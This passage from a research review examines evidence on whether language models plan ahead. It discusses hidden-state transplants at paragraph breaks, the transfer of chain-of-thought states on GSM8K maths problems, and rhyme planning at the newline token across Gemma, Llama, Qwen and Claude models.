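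The similarity was 0.62 at the original break, 0.45 when the inserted newline came five tokens early, and 0.31 when it came five tokens late. The results varied widely from token to token. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a double newline can trigger a plan for the next paragraph in some cases, but not generally.

Inserting a double newline shortly before the real break, in the middle of an unfinished sentence, raised the similarity to the second paragraph to 0.45, compared with about 0.12 for an ordinary token there. The words before the newline were still about the first topic, so Gemma must have retrieved the second topic from the request when it processed the newline. Some of the texts presumably continued the interrupted sentence instead, which would explain why the score is lower than at the real break.

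After the paragraph break, the inserted newline had the opposite effect. Unaltered tokens in the second paragraph scored 0.65 on average, but a double newline inserted five tokens in scored 0.31. The state carried less of the second topic even though the request and the start of the paragraph both pointed to it. The drop makes more sense if the state mainly reflects what is likely to come next, since a store of the current topic should not lose it this way. Gemma had been asked for two paragraphs, so a break in the second could be followed by the rest of the sentence, a closing remark or the end of the answer.

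These comparisons between tests are rough because the same condition has two scores. Replacing the original double newline with a double newline changes nothing, so the 0.62 here should equal the 0.48 from the position test. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 0.14, which is nearly as large as the drop from 0.62 to 0.45. Subtracting 0.14 from the score for the early insertion would still leave 0.31, well above 0.12, so the main finding still holds. It is less certain that the finding is specific to paragraph breaks, because the experiment has no control with another inserted token, such as a comma or a full stop, and any interruption might change what Gemma writes.

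### A plan made at the boundary, or what the next words need

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that Gemma creates or refines its plan for the next paragraph "just in time", as it processes the double newline. On this reading, the hidden state at the double newline contains the resulting plan.

The same data could also be explained by a more modest hypothesis, that every state holds roughly what the next few predictions require. Information about Mayan architecture does not help predict the next word in the middle of a sentence about blockchain, but it is needed at the double newline, because even the first words of the new paragraph depend on it. The information would then appear suddenly because it had just become relevant, and Gemma would not need to process the boundary differently from any other token.

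Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, provide some support for this from a method without transplants. They trained a network to compress blocks of hidden states into a limited set of codes, then measured how much the code for one block reveals about the code for another. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = H(Z_A) - H(Z_A \mid Z_B)$$

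Here $H(Z_A)$ is the uncertainty about the first code, and $H(Z_A \mid Z_B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the second is known. The difference is zero when the codes are independent and grows as one predicts the other better. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied this measure to states from before the output and states from later in the text, using an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and natural language. The earlier states were informative mainly about the next token when local syntax determined the text, but they also carried information about later tokens when the task required looking further ahead. They use the values only to compare conditions within a setting, so the values don't give a horizon in tokens that would apply to Gemma. But the results suggest that a short horizon in one task is no evidence of a fixed limit in the model.

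The story experiment by Jung and colleagues, on newer models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, fits the same pattern. Hidden states predicted the types of at least four later events better than base rates did, but they clearly outperformed text-only predictors only for the next event. All the main tests used states from the ends of events, so they can't show whether this advantage appears suddenly at that point, as the topic does in Gemma. Jung and colleagues also caution that such information need not come from a dedicated planning computation.

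The modest reading accounts for the low scores before the break, the rise at an early double newline and the fall at a late one. A plan made at the boundary is also compatible with these results, but supporting that idea requires evidence that the state contains more about the paragraph than its subject, which none of the three tests measures. The tests also transplant the state without its original context, so they can't show how much Gemma relies on the double newline in normal writing. *Where's the Plan?* found that rhymes were readable at the line boundary in three model families, but only one of the models tested relied on that information.

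An experiment could distinguish the two readings by making the second topic useful before the paragraph break. The prompt could ask Gemma to end the blockchain paragraph with a sentence that leads into Mayan architecture without naming it. If each state holds the information used for the next predictions, the states just before that sentence should carry the Mayan topic. If Gemma plans only at paragraph boundaries, those states should carry as little of it as they did in the original test, and the transition should be worse.

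## Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5: moving states out of written reasoning

The paragraph experiments could only score how closely one text resembled another. Maths problems allow a stricter test because each has a single correct answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day.

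Language models do much better on such problems when they write out their steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether a single state taken from one of these written solutions could make the model solve the problem when it wasn't asked for steps. They ran the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) on all 1,319 test problems.

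1. Ask the model to solve a problem step by step, and save the states of every token it writes, at every other layer and the last one.
2. Give it the same problem with the instruction "Answer only with the final numeric result. Do not show steps."
3. At one layer, overwrite the state at the last position of this second prompt with one of the saved states.
4. Let the model write up to 400 tokens, and count a success if the last number is the correct answer.

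Unlike a neutral prompt, this receiving prompt contains the whole problem, so a correct answer has two possible explanations. The state may carry content from the solution, such as an intermediate result or the next step. Or it may carry only a way of responding, which leads the model to start reasoning in writing about the problem in the prompt.

| Correct answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
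|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no transplant | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Step by step, no transplant | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Individual transplants, early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Individual transplants, middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Individual transplants, late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| Problems solved by at least one transplant | 99.5 | 99.7 |

### Thousands of attempts per problem

The last row counts a problem as solved if any transplant from any token and layer succeeds, so its higher score doesn't show that transplants beat step-by-step reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up published in November, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report that the written solutions average 172 tokens for Llama and 246 for Qwen. With about half the layers tested, each problem gets roughly 2,750 attempts for Llama and 3,400 for Qwen.

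With this many attempts, the overall result can be high even if each attempt rarely succeeds, as with the best of 64 texts in the Gemma layer test. If 2,750 attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2% per attempt would be enough to reach 99.6%. Transplants are not independent, because neighboring tokens have similar states, but the figure still reflects only the best of a very large number of attempts. Identifying the successful attempt also requires knowing the answer.

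Studies of repeated sampling have the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that the chance of solving a task at least once in $k$ tries approaches 100% as $k$ grows, provided a correct answer is possible. The paper argues that this measure confuses ability with luck, especially for numerical answers, where few values are plausible. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama 3 8B and a larger Llama model, on GSM8K and other benchmarks. The share of problems solved at least once kept rising with the number of samples, without any transplant. Mehrafarin and colleagues don't report how many problems their models would solve in a few thousand ordinary attempts, a comparison needed to interpret the 99.5%.

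The rates for individual transplants range from about 20 to 35%, depending on the layer group. These are clearly above the answer-only rates but far below the rates for step-by-step reasoning.

Llama's written solution was wrong for 211 problems, and at least one transplant succeeded on 205 of them. Here too, the success rate is more informative than the maximum. On the median problem, 8.1% of transplants, or over 200, gave the correct answer, which is too many to dismiss as a few lucky hits. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that these failed solutions still contained the information needed to solve the problem. But the model may have solved the problem from scratch. In one printed example, Llama's original solution to a question about feeding three cats omits the multiplication by three. The successful state comes from near the start of that solution, and after the transplant Llama writes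 a new calculation that includes all three cats, a number it could have read from the prompt.

Transplants succeeded more often when the original solution was correct. In 82% of comparisons between a correctly solved problem and an incorrectly solved one, the success rate was higher for the correctly solved problem. This could be because correct solutions contain more usable information, or because they tend to belong to easier problems, on which any new attempt is more likely to succeed.

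### Verbs beat numbers, and early tokens beat late ones

Mehrafarin and colleagues labeled each token by its role in the solution. Verbs had the highest success rate in both models (41.8% for Llama and 47.4% for Qwen), followed by entities such as "Janet" and "ducks" (36.1% and 39.6%). Numbers used as inputs to a calculation had the lowest (13.2% and 11.5%). The results of calculations had success rates of only 19.2% and 11.9%, although one would expect these states to be the most useful if transplants worked by passing on partial answers.

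Success also declined over the course of the solution. The success rate fell from 33.6% for states from the first quarter to 22.0% for those from the last quarter in Llama, and from 36.0% to 23.2% in Qwen.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if the states passed on the answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the final answer from hidden states at each point in a written solution. When a model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times, the networks' accuracy stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%. On easier tasks, early states gave a rough hint of the answer, but the predictions became stable only near the end. So holding the answer is unlikely to be the reason early tokens do best. They could still hold an outline of the solution, or just the decision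 to write one.

The text generated after the transplants helps explain both patterns. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs into types. The table shows the four main types, each with its share among transplants from the first and last quarters of the solution and its overall success rate.

| What Llama wrote | First quarter (%) | Last quarter (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 21.9 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
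| Mostly equations | 19.5 | 15.3 | 51.8 |
| One abbreviated step | 8.6 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| Only a final answer | 32.9 | 48.6 | 10.8 |

The remaining outputs were empty, meaningless or lacked a numerical answer. When Llama went straight to a number, it was right 10.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 8.7% without a transplant. When it reasoned in full, it was right 62.5% of the time. Nearly all the benefit of a transplant therefore appears when Llama writes out its reasoning.

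The output types also account for most of the difference between early and late tokens, because late states less often get Llama to write out a solution. If transplants from the last quarter produced each type of output as often as those from the first quarter, but kept their own success rate for each type, the published rates imply that their overall success would rise from about 22% to about 30%. The same calculation gives 32% for the first quarter.

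### One word may be enough

The printed examples suggest that verbs do better than numbers because the labels describe the word a state is about to produce. In one example, Mehrafarin and colleagues transplant a state labeled "increases" at Llama's last layer, and Llama's output begins "increases the value of the house". A last-layer state determines only the next token, so this must be the state that predicted "increases", not one computed after reading it. In all five printed cases from layer 13 or above, the output begins with the labeled word.

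If so, a state labeled as a number makes the model start with a number, and under an instruction to give only a number, the answer will often end there. States for the various kinds of numbers led to a bare final answer in 69 to 81% of cases. A state labeled as a verb makes the model start mid-sentence, so it has to write more to complete the sentence. Verb states led to full reasoning in 30.4% of cases, and more than 60% of those texts reached the correct answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that language tokens encode richer information about the solution, but the difference in the first word could produce much of the contrast.

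Qwen's success rate was highest, at 35.3%, for transplants at the last layer. These supply only the first word, like the revealed-token baseline with K = 1. Llama's success rate was highest at layer 17, at 32.7%, so its states may have contributed something beyond the first word.

Changing the first word is known to have this effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models questions without asking for steps, forced each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn and let the model continue normally. Some continuations were step-by-step solutions. Choosing the continuation with the most confident answer, without checking it against the correct one, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B and from 34.8% to 63.2% for the larger PaLM-2 L.

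### A fixed switch that knows nothing about the problem

A stronger test of the second explanation gives the model a vector that cannot contain any part of the solution. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on several models, including the same Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for components that differ between step-by-step and answer-only prompts, then strengthened one at layer 19, only while the model was choosing its first token.

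The intervention raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% with an answer-only prompt to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for a step-by-step prompt. (The answer-only figure is higher than the 8.7% above because the prompts differ.) Using the same component for every question closed 89% of the gap between the two prompts. A simple vector, the average difference between states under the two kinds of prompt, raised Llama's accuracy to 68.4%, but it did little for Gemma 3 4B and nothing for Qwen3-4B. In one Llama example, the intervention changed the most likely first token from a number or dollar sign to "Let", a common opening for an explanation.

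He and colleagues show that a switch is enough to get most of the benefit on this benchmark. That doesn't prove the transplants work the same way, but one result from Mehrafarin and colleagues fits the idea well. They looked for the single combination of layer and relative position in the solution that solved the most problems. The best was in the first quarter and solved 71% or 80% of the problems, depending on how much text Llama could write afterwards. No location in the other three quarters solved more than 24%.

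Luck explains little of this 80%, because the location is the same for every problem. The figure is almost as high as Llama's step-by-step accuracy. Solutions to different problems tend to start similarly and then diverge, so one would expect a position near the beginning, where little of the solution exists yet, to hold a common signal to start reasoning.

### What random vectors rule out

Mehrafarin and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance at the last position would do. For 100 problems, they took the roughly 65,000 transplants that had worked in Llama and replaced each state $h$ with a noisier vector of the same length:

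$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h \rVert \left(\alpha\, \hat{h} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; \hat{u}\right)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the direction of the original state, $\hat{u}$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original state. The success rate fell from 100% to 82.5% at $\alpha = 0.75$, 67.0% at 0.5 and 33.3% at 0.25. With an entirely random direction, 20.7% of the transplants succeeded.

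The steady decline shows that the state's direction matters, but not what that direction encodes, because a random vector lacks both a signal to start reasoning and an intermediate result. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the original states score 100% only because the researchers selected the successful ones, and any change could only lower the score. They left out the failures to avoid counting chance successes, but as a result we don't know how often random vectors work overall.

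The 20.7% success rate with random vectors is another reason to discount the 99.5%. It amounts to an average of about 135 successes per problem. These are surely spread very unevenly, but random vectors would probably solve a good share of the 100 problems at least once too.

States from the solution of a different problem would have been a better control, because they would keep the signal to reason but remove the relevant content.

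### The evidence for transferred content

Some results do suggest that the states carry content. When Llama gave only a final answer, it was right 15.3% of the time with states from the last quarter of the solution and 9.1% with states from the first quarter, as one would expect if late states sometimes carry the answer itself. Llama also solved the most problems with last-quarter states when the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens of output, which left little room for new reasoning. But this result came only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer, so it is again a maximum over many attempts.

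Such a transfer would be unsurprising, because the number should be available in a state just before the words "Final Answer". The effect is small next to the roughly 50-point gap between a bare answer and full reasoning. This evidence suggests that the switch into written reasoning explains most of the successes on GSM8K, and that the transplanted state supplies the answer or part of the solution in a minority of them.

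### The November 2026 follow-up

Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the work to 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, film recommendations and questions about sarcasm. They used the same two models and labeled every state of a written solution "recovering" if transplanting it gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

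Linear probes distinguished recovering states from failed ones on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes beat two controls that used only a state's position. However, neither control accounts for the type of word that follows a state, and a probe that only distinguished states before verbs from states before numbers would do well on arithmetic.

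The researchers then built a separate vector for each question $q$ from the states of its own solution:

$$d_q \propto c_q^+ - 0.5\, c_q^-$$

The vector $c_q^+$ is the average of the recovering states, and $c_q^-$ is the average of the failed states. The researchers turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along $d_q$, without changing its length, and let the model generate text. They also averaged these vectors over all questions of a task and tested the result on the same questions.

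| Accuracy (%) | Llama, 25 tasks | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, 25 tasks | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46 | 9 | 52 | 20 |
| Step by step | 69 | 85 | 77 | 90 |
| Question's own direction | 85 | 86 | 86 | 83 |
| Average of failed states | 9 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| Direction averaged over the task | 46 | 32 | 50 | 44 |

With their own directions, both models beat step-by-step reasoning on average while writing 19 tokens per question instead of 197 (Llama) or 245 (Qwen). Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that a written chain of reasoning is not the shortest way to reach the answer.

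But the researchers needed the correct answer to build each direction, and 22 of the 25 tasks offer a fixed set of options, so a direction can simply contain the answer they selected for. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "True", the recovering states are the ones that make the model say "True", and their average will push it toward that word. On true-or-false logic expressions, Llama scored 100% with an average of three tokens, but only 7%, far below guessing, with the average of the failed states. When the researchers trained a network to predict the directions from the answer-only prompt, without the correct answer, the predicted directions did not change accuracy.

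This also suggests why the averaged direction had no effect overall, since pushes toward "True" and "False" largely cancel out over a whole task. Mehrafarin and Konstas take this to mean that each question has its own task-solving direction, but the result would look the same if the directions mostly encoded which option was correct.

Arithmetic is more informative, because the answers are open-ended and the models usually compute them in writing. On GSM8K, Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens when given a question's own direction. GSM8K and another arithmetic task were the only tasks where the averaged direction added more than ten points in both models. Its gain on GSM8K was 30% of the gain from individual directions for Llama and 38% for Qwen. On the other task, it was 58% for both. An average over 1,319 different problems cannot contain the solution to any one of them, so this part of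 the gain must come from a general change in how the model responds.

The remaining part could be content from the solution, or the average may be a poor version of the switch, since the fixed component that He and colleagues strengthened brought the same Llama model to 73.3%. The failed states don't resolve which explanation is right. They come from the same solutions but don't help, so not every state from written reasoning turns reasoning on. With their average in place, Llama wrote only four tokens per question, compared with 17 for the average of the recovering states, so the two sets differ in the response they trigger as well as in any content.

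The follow-up therefore confirms that a shared switch exists for arithmetic, but it doesn't separate that switch from transferred content in the individual directions. Changing a number in the source problem would separate the two. If Janet's ducks laid 20 eggs in the source run and 16 in the receiving prompt, a model that used content from the moved state should tend toward $26, while a model that only started reasoning about the visible problem should answer $18.

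## Rhyming couplets: moving the newline state between poems

Rhyming couplets allow a controlled comparison that the maths experiments lacked. Two poems can differ only in the last word of the first line, which determines how the second line should end. An experimenter can replace the newline's hidden state in one poem with the one from the other poem and see which rhyme the model writes.

The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the newline, so a state that affects only the next word or two can hardly change it. The result is also easy to score, because a pronouncing dictionary shows whether two words rhyme. This avoids using an embedding model, which may favor opening words.

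The receiving prompt also changes what the test measures. Unlike a neutral prompt, it still contains the original first line, and the model can attend to that line's last word at every later step. If the model writes the new rhyme anyway, the transplanted newline state had more influence than that word. If the model keeps the old rhyme, the newline state may still have contained the new one without the model using it.

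### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began this line of research in 2025. In the example Anthropic uses to explain the work, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model Claude 3.5 Haiku ends the second with "a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues decomposed the model's activations into features and found that some for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. They then suppressed these features and added one for "green", one token at a time. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that this changed the ending only when done at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end on that word 70% of the time.

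This is strong evidence that the newline can control the ending in Claude, but the researchers added a feature to its state instead of transplanting the state. They did not report how strongly they added it, so we can't tell from the 70% how much the ordinary newline state contributes. They also found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public.

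### Reading the rhyme at the newline

Nicole Ma and Nick Rui carried out the test on open models in *Where's the Plan?*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word from a single token's hidden state, and tested the probes on the other 200.

Probes on the newline did much better than probes on the words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In ordinary text, probes eight tokens before the target word did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The newline's advantage over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the largest difference in accuracy at any layer rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the difference was indistinguishable from zero in models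 of up to eight billion parameters but clear in the largest models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B.

However, a rhyme depends on the earlier line as well as the later one, so a probe can predict "night" or "light" fairly well from a newline state that contains only a copy of "fright". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline might accumulate such information through attention without any later token using it.

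### One model follows the newline

Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines. One pair is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They replaced the newline's state in the "fright" poem with the one from the "fear" poem. The transplant succeeds if the second line rhymes with "fear", even though the text still contains "fright". As printed, both prompts also include the opening of the second line ("and hoped that"), so the transplant cannot work by changing the word right after the newline. For comparison, they also transplanted the state of the rhyme word, which is the last word of the first line. They drew 20 samples per pair, or 100 for each condition.

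The table shows how often the line took the source poem's rhyme when they replaced the state at every layer.

| Model | Transplant at the rhyme word (%) | Transplant at the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

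Transplanting the newline state also changed at most 7% of lines in five smaller Qwen3 and Llama models. The result for Qwen3 0.6B is weak evidence, because even a transplant at the rhyme word changed only 1% of its lines. The comparison is convincing for the larger models, because a transplant at the rhyme word easily changes their rhyme and a probe can read the rhyme at the newline, but replacing the newline state does almost nothing.

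This is the clearest case so far of a state that contains information about a future word that the model doesn't use when producing that word. These transplants cover all layers, so the result can't be due to choosing the wrong layer.

In Gemma 3 27B, the effect also appears when only one layer's state is replaced. Replacing the newline's state works best at layer 33 of 62, where 63% of the lines switched rhymes (95% interval 48 to 78%). Ma and Rui calculated this interval by resampling the five pairs instead of treating the 100 lines as independent, which avoids the problem in the Gemma paragraph comparison. But with so few pairs, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow. A t-interval with four degrees of freedom, estimated from theirs, would be roughly 39 to 87%.

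So the size of the effect is uncertain, but its existence is not. The rates for the individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%, far above anything in the other models. A larger experiment with a different method gave the same result. Ma and Rui computed a steering vector, the average difference between states from poems with two different rhymes, and added it to the state during generation:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old rhyme}})$$

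The steering experiment used ten rhymes, with 100 training lines for each. Steering at the newline produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B, but had no visible effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models. The rate in Gemma may be higher than with the transplant partly because steering multiplies the difference between the rhymes by 1.5.

### From the rhyme word to the newline

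In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the rhyme word's state works well in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as the newline begins to matter. After that point, later tokens apparently get the rhyme from the newline rather than from the rhyme word. Ma and Rui report that in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, replacing the rhyme word's state has a strong effect throughout the layers.

To find out how the rhyme reaches the newline, they looked for attention heads there that attend to the rhyme word. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 give it at least 95% of their attention. Replacing one head's output with its output from the other poem changed nothing, and neither did replacing the top three. When they replaced the top five, 46% of lines switched rhyme. One explanation is that when only a few heads are replaced, the others still carry the old rhyme.

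These replacements also carry over anything else that differs at the newline. A stricter version isolates the route from the rhyme word:

1. Run the "fright" poem with only the rhyme word's state replaced by that of "fear", and save what each head then writes at the newline.
2. Run the unaltered "fright" poem and insert the saved outputs of the chosen heads at the newline.

Replacing the whole state at layer 33 switched 63% of lines, and the five heads switched 57%, or 90% as many. Randomly chosen heads and heads that attend to the comma had no effect, nor did replacing the outputs of the feed-forward networks at the newline.

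The route is well supported, but the exact number of heads is less certain. The rate stayed between 44 and 57% for five to nine heads and fell to 32% for fifteen, and all these figures come from the same five pairs. If attention copies information about "fear" to the newline and the feed-forward networks there contribute nothing to the switch, the newline state may contain only the sound to rhyme with, not a chosen word such as "appear".

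In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues tried to steer models toward particular words. They computed a vector from couplets ending in "night" and couplets ending in "light", then added it at the newline of a poem that could end in either. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than when they steered toward a whole family of rhymes. Claude's newline, which has features for "rabbit" and "habit", may therefore hold more specific information than Gemma's.

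### Two copies of the rhyme

Maar and colleagues compared steering at the rhyme word with steering at the newline in 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, they used 85 lines to compute steering vectors and 20 for testing. Steering at the rhyme word changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

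This agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2, and adds a smaller model to the list. Gemma 2 9B's double newline also carried the subject of the next paragraph. The model may therefore use line boundaries outside poetry too, although the paragraph transplants did not test whether it uses that information in its original context.

Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in a single component of Gemma 2 9B's activations. The component responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after a first line ending in such a word, but not to the newline after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar component in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the newline, as one would expect given that steering at the newline does not affect this model.

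In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. They attend to both the rhyme word and the newline, and in four worked examples they accounted for 59 to 93% of the effect of steering on the next token. Maar and colleagues suspect that steering at the newline is weaker than steering at the rhyme word because some information bypasses the newline.

Gemma 3 27B also still rhymed when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the newline or the rhyme word alone. It failed to complete couplets well only when they blocked both. The newline is therefore not necessary for the rhyme, even in a model whose rhymes follow a transplanted newline. The transplant shows which copy of the rhyme information the model usually uses when the two differ, which never happens in ordinary writing.

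### Small models: a strong push that lasts one word

Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. The poems had four lines, and the prompt stopped at the newline after the third, so the model had to write the whole fourth line.

One set of experiments imitated the Claude study. At the newline, Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and added a feature for a different word. In Gemma 2 2B, the poems needed a rhyme with "about", and the added word was "around". The new line began with "around" in 703 of 720 steered samples and in none without steering. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". Results were similar in Llama 3.2 1B, where the added word began 470 of 540 lines.

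The intervention therefore had a strong effect, but at the start of the line instead of the end. The newline is the last token of the prompt here, so its state directly determines the next word. Jacopin also selected features by the words they promote in the output. Such features are good at making a model write a word immediately, but they may have little to do with an ending six words later. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced their features back from a completed rhyme.

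In Gemma 2 2B, the number of lines in the new rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 of 720. Some of those lines merely repeated "around" at the end. Without them, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin also counts only the lines in which "around" does not appear before the last word. That number falls from 20 to 4, and Jacopin concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would otherwise have produced. This doesn't follow, because nearly every steered line starts with "around" and is therefore excluded from the count.

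### Replacing the whole newline state in Gemma 2 2B

Because the features might have been the wrong ones, Jacopin then tried a transplant, which needs no features. The two poems in each pair differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin moved the newline's state from one poem to the other, at one layer or at all of them, and had the model write the fourth line. Seven pairings, with three random seeds per pairing and 60 samples per seed, gave 1,260 lines per condition.

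After the all-layer transplant, 11 of the 1,260 lines took the source poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the transplant. Single-layer transplants produced 10 such lines. Neither difference is statistically significant, and Jacopin estimates that the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

These numbers are harder to judge because the model produced the expected rhyme in only 28 to 30% of lines, with or without the transplant. A model that took its rhyme entirely from the newline would have switched rhymes in only about 350 lines. The 11 switches are still far fewer than that, so the main finding holds for Gemma 2 2B.

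Three controls support it:

- Replacing a state with itself changed nothing.
- A source poem whose third line ended in a word with the same rhyme made no significant difference to how often the model rhymed.
- Replacing a token in the middle of the line, where both poems have identical states, also had no effect.

These checks show that the code works and that the procedure does not disturb rhyming in general. They don't include a transplant at the rhyme word, which would have shown whether the method can change a rhyme in this model. Ma and Rui's results for the slightly newer Gemma 3 models are partial evidence that it can. In the versions with one and four billion parameters, the rhyme word's state redirected 37% and 78% of lines, respectively, and the newline's state redirected at most 1%.

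The newline states of the two poems did differ, with cosine similarities as low as 0.925. After the transplant, 33 lines opened with the last word of the source poem's third line, compared with 4 before. So the newline state held information about which word had just ended the line, and this affected the next word but not the rhyme.

The transplant covers only Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines when the third line introduced a new rhyme, too few for a useful test. Jacopin thinks the results limit how far the Claude finding generalizes but don't refute it.

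### How models rhyme without using the newline

If the model doesn't use the newline, it has to get the rhyme from the first line some other way. Hanna and Ameisen describe how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters do this. They generated 985 first lines, had the models complete the couplets, and traced which features led to the rhyming word.

They found features for the sound of the rhyme at the last word of the first line. These features have little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of the second line, other features signal that it is about to finish, and attention then brings the sound forward from the first line's last word.

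Changing these features had the expected effects. Strengthening the features that signal the approaching end of a line made Qwen3 models above the smallest size produce a rhyme more than two words early. Suppressing them reduced the rate of correct rhymes from 100% to below 20%, in couplets chosen because the model had originally rhymed. Replacing the sound features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, a moderate success given that the largest one normally rhymes only 60% of the time.

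This fits Ma and Rui's transplant results well. Qwen3 rhymes by going back, late, to the last word of the first line, so it has little need for a copy at the newline. The steering result at the end of the first line doesn't contradict this, because the features there are on that last word.

The two feature and steering studies disagree more about what happens in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models filled in a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must already have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen compared lines written with and without steering toward a new rhyme. With steering still on, the new rhyme was no more likely after a steered line than after an original one.

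The tests differ enough that both results can be right. A line can pass the first test because of the last few words alone, as when "in the" makes "night" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this kind of short-range preparation in their largest models. Their comparison could also miss a small effect of the wording, because the steering was already pushing the model toward the rhyme.

### The same gap in a story about animals

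Outside poetry, too, a state can contain information about a future word without having much influence on that word. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A small probe applied to the last token of the request could predict which of four common animals Llama 3 8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). Some scores for the Qwen3 models were close to 0.6, and others were below 0.5.

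Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's state at every layer with the state from a request that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the new sentences contained the other request's animal, and most kept the original one. The story's opening was still in the prompt, so the model could use it to choose the animal again.

The probe may have predicted the animal from the setting alone, since a garden makes some animals more likely than others. The sentences contained little evidence that the model had selected an animal in advance. In the printed example, "a small, curious fox" could just as well have been "a small, curious cat."

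### Size, family or method

Whether a model uses the newline depends on more than its size. Gemma 3 seems to have a size threshold, since the effect is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion. But steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and neither steering nor transplants at the newline work in Llama 3 with 70 billion. Jacopin's models are all small enough that size could explain the negative results, although model family could also explain some of them.

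All the positive cases among open models come from the Gemma family. One known difference is that Gemma treats the comma and newline at the end of a line as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them. Separate tokens may make it easier to develop a specialized newline state, but they are not enough, since the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and do not use the newline. Ma and Rui do not identify the cause. Comparing checkpoints from a single model's training would show whether use of the newline emerges gradually or suddenly, and whether rhyming improves at the same time.

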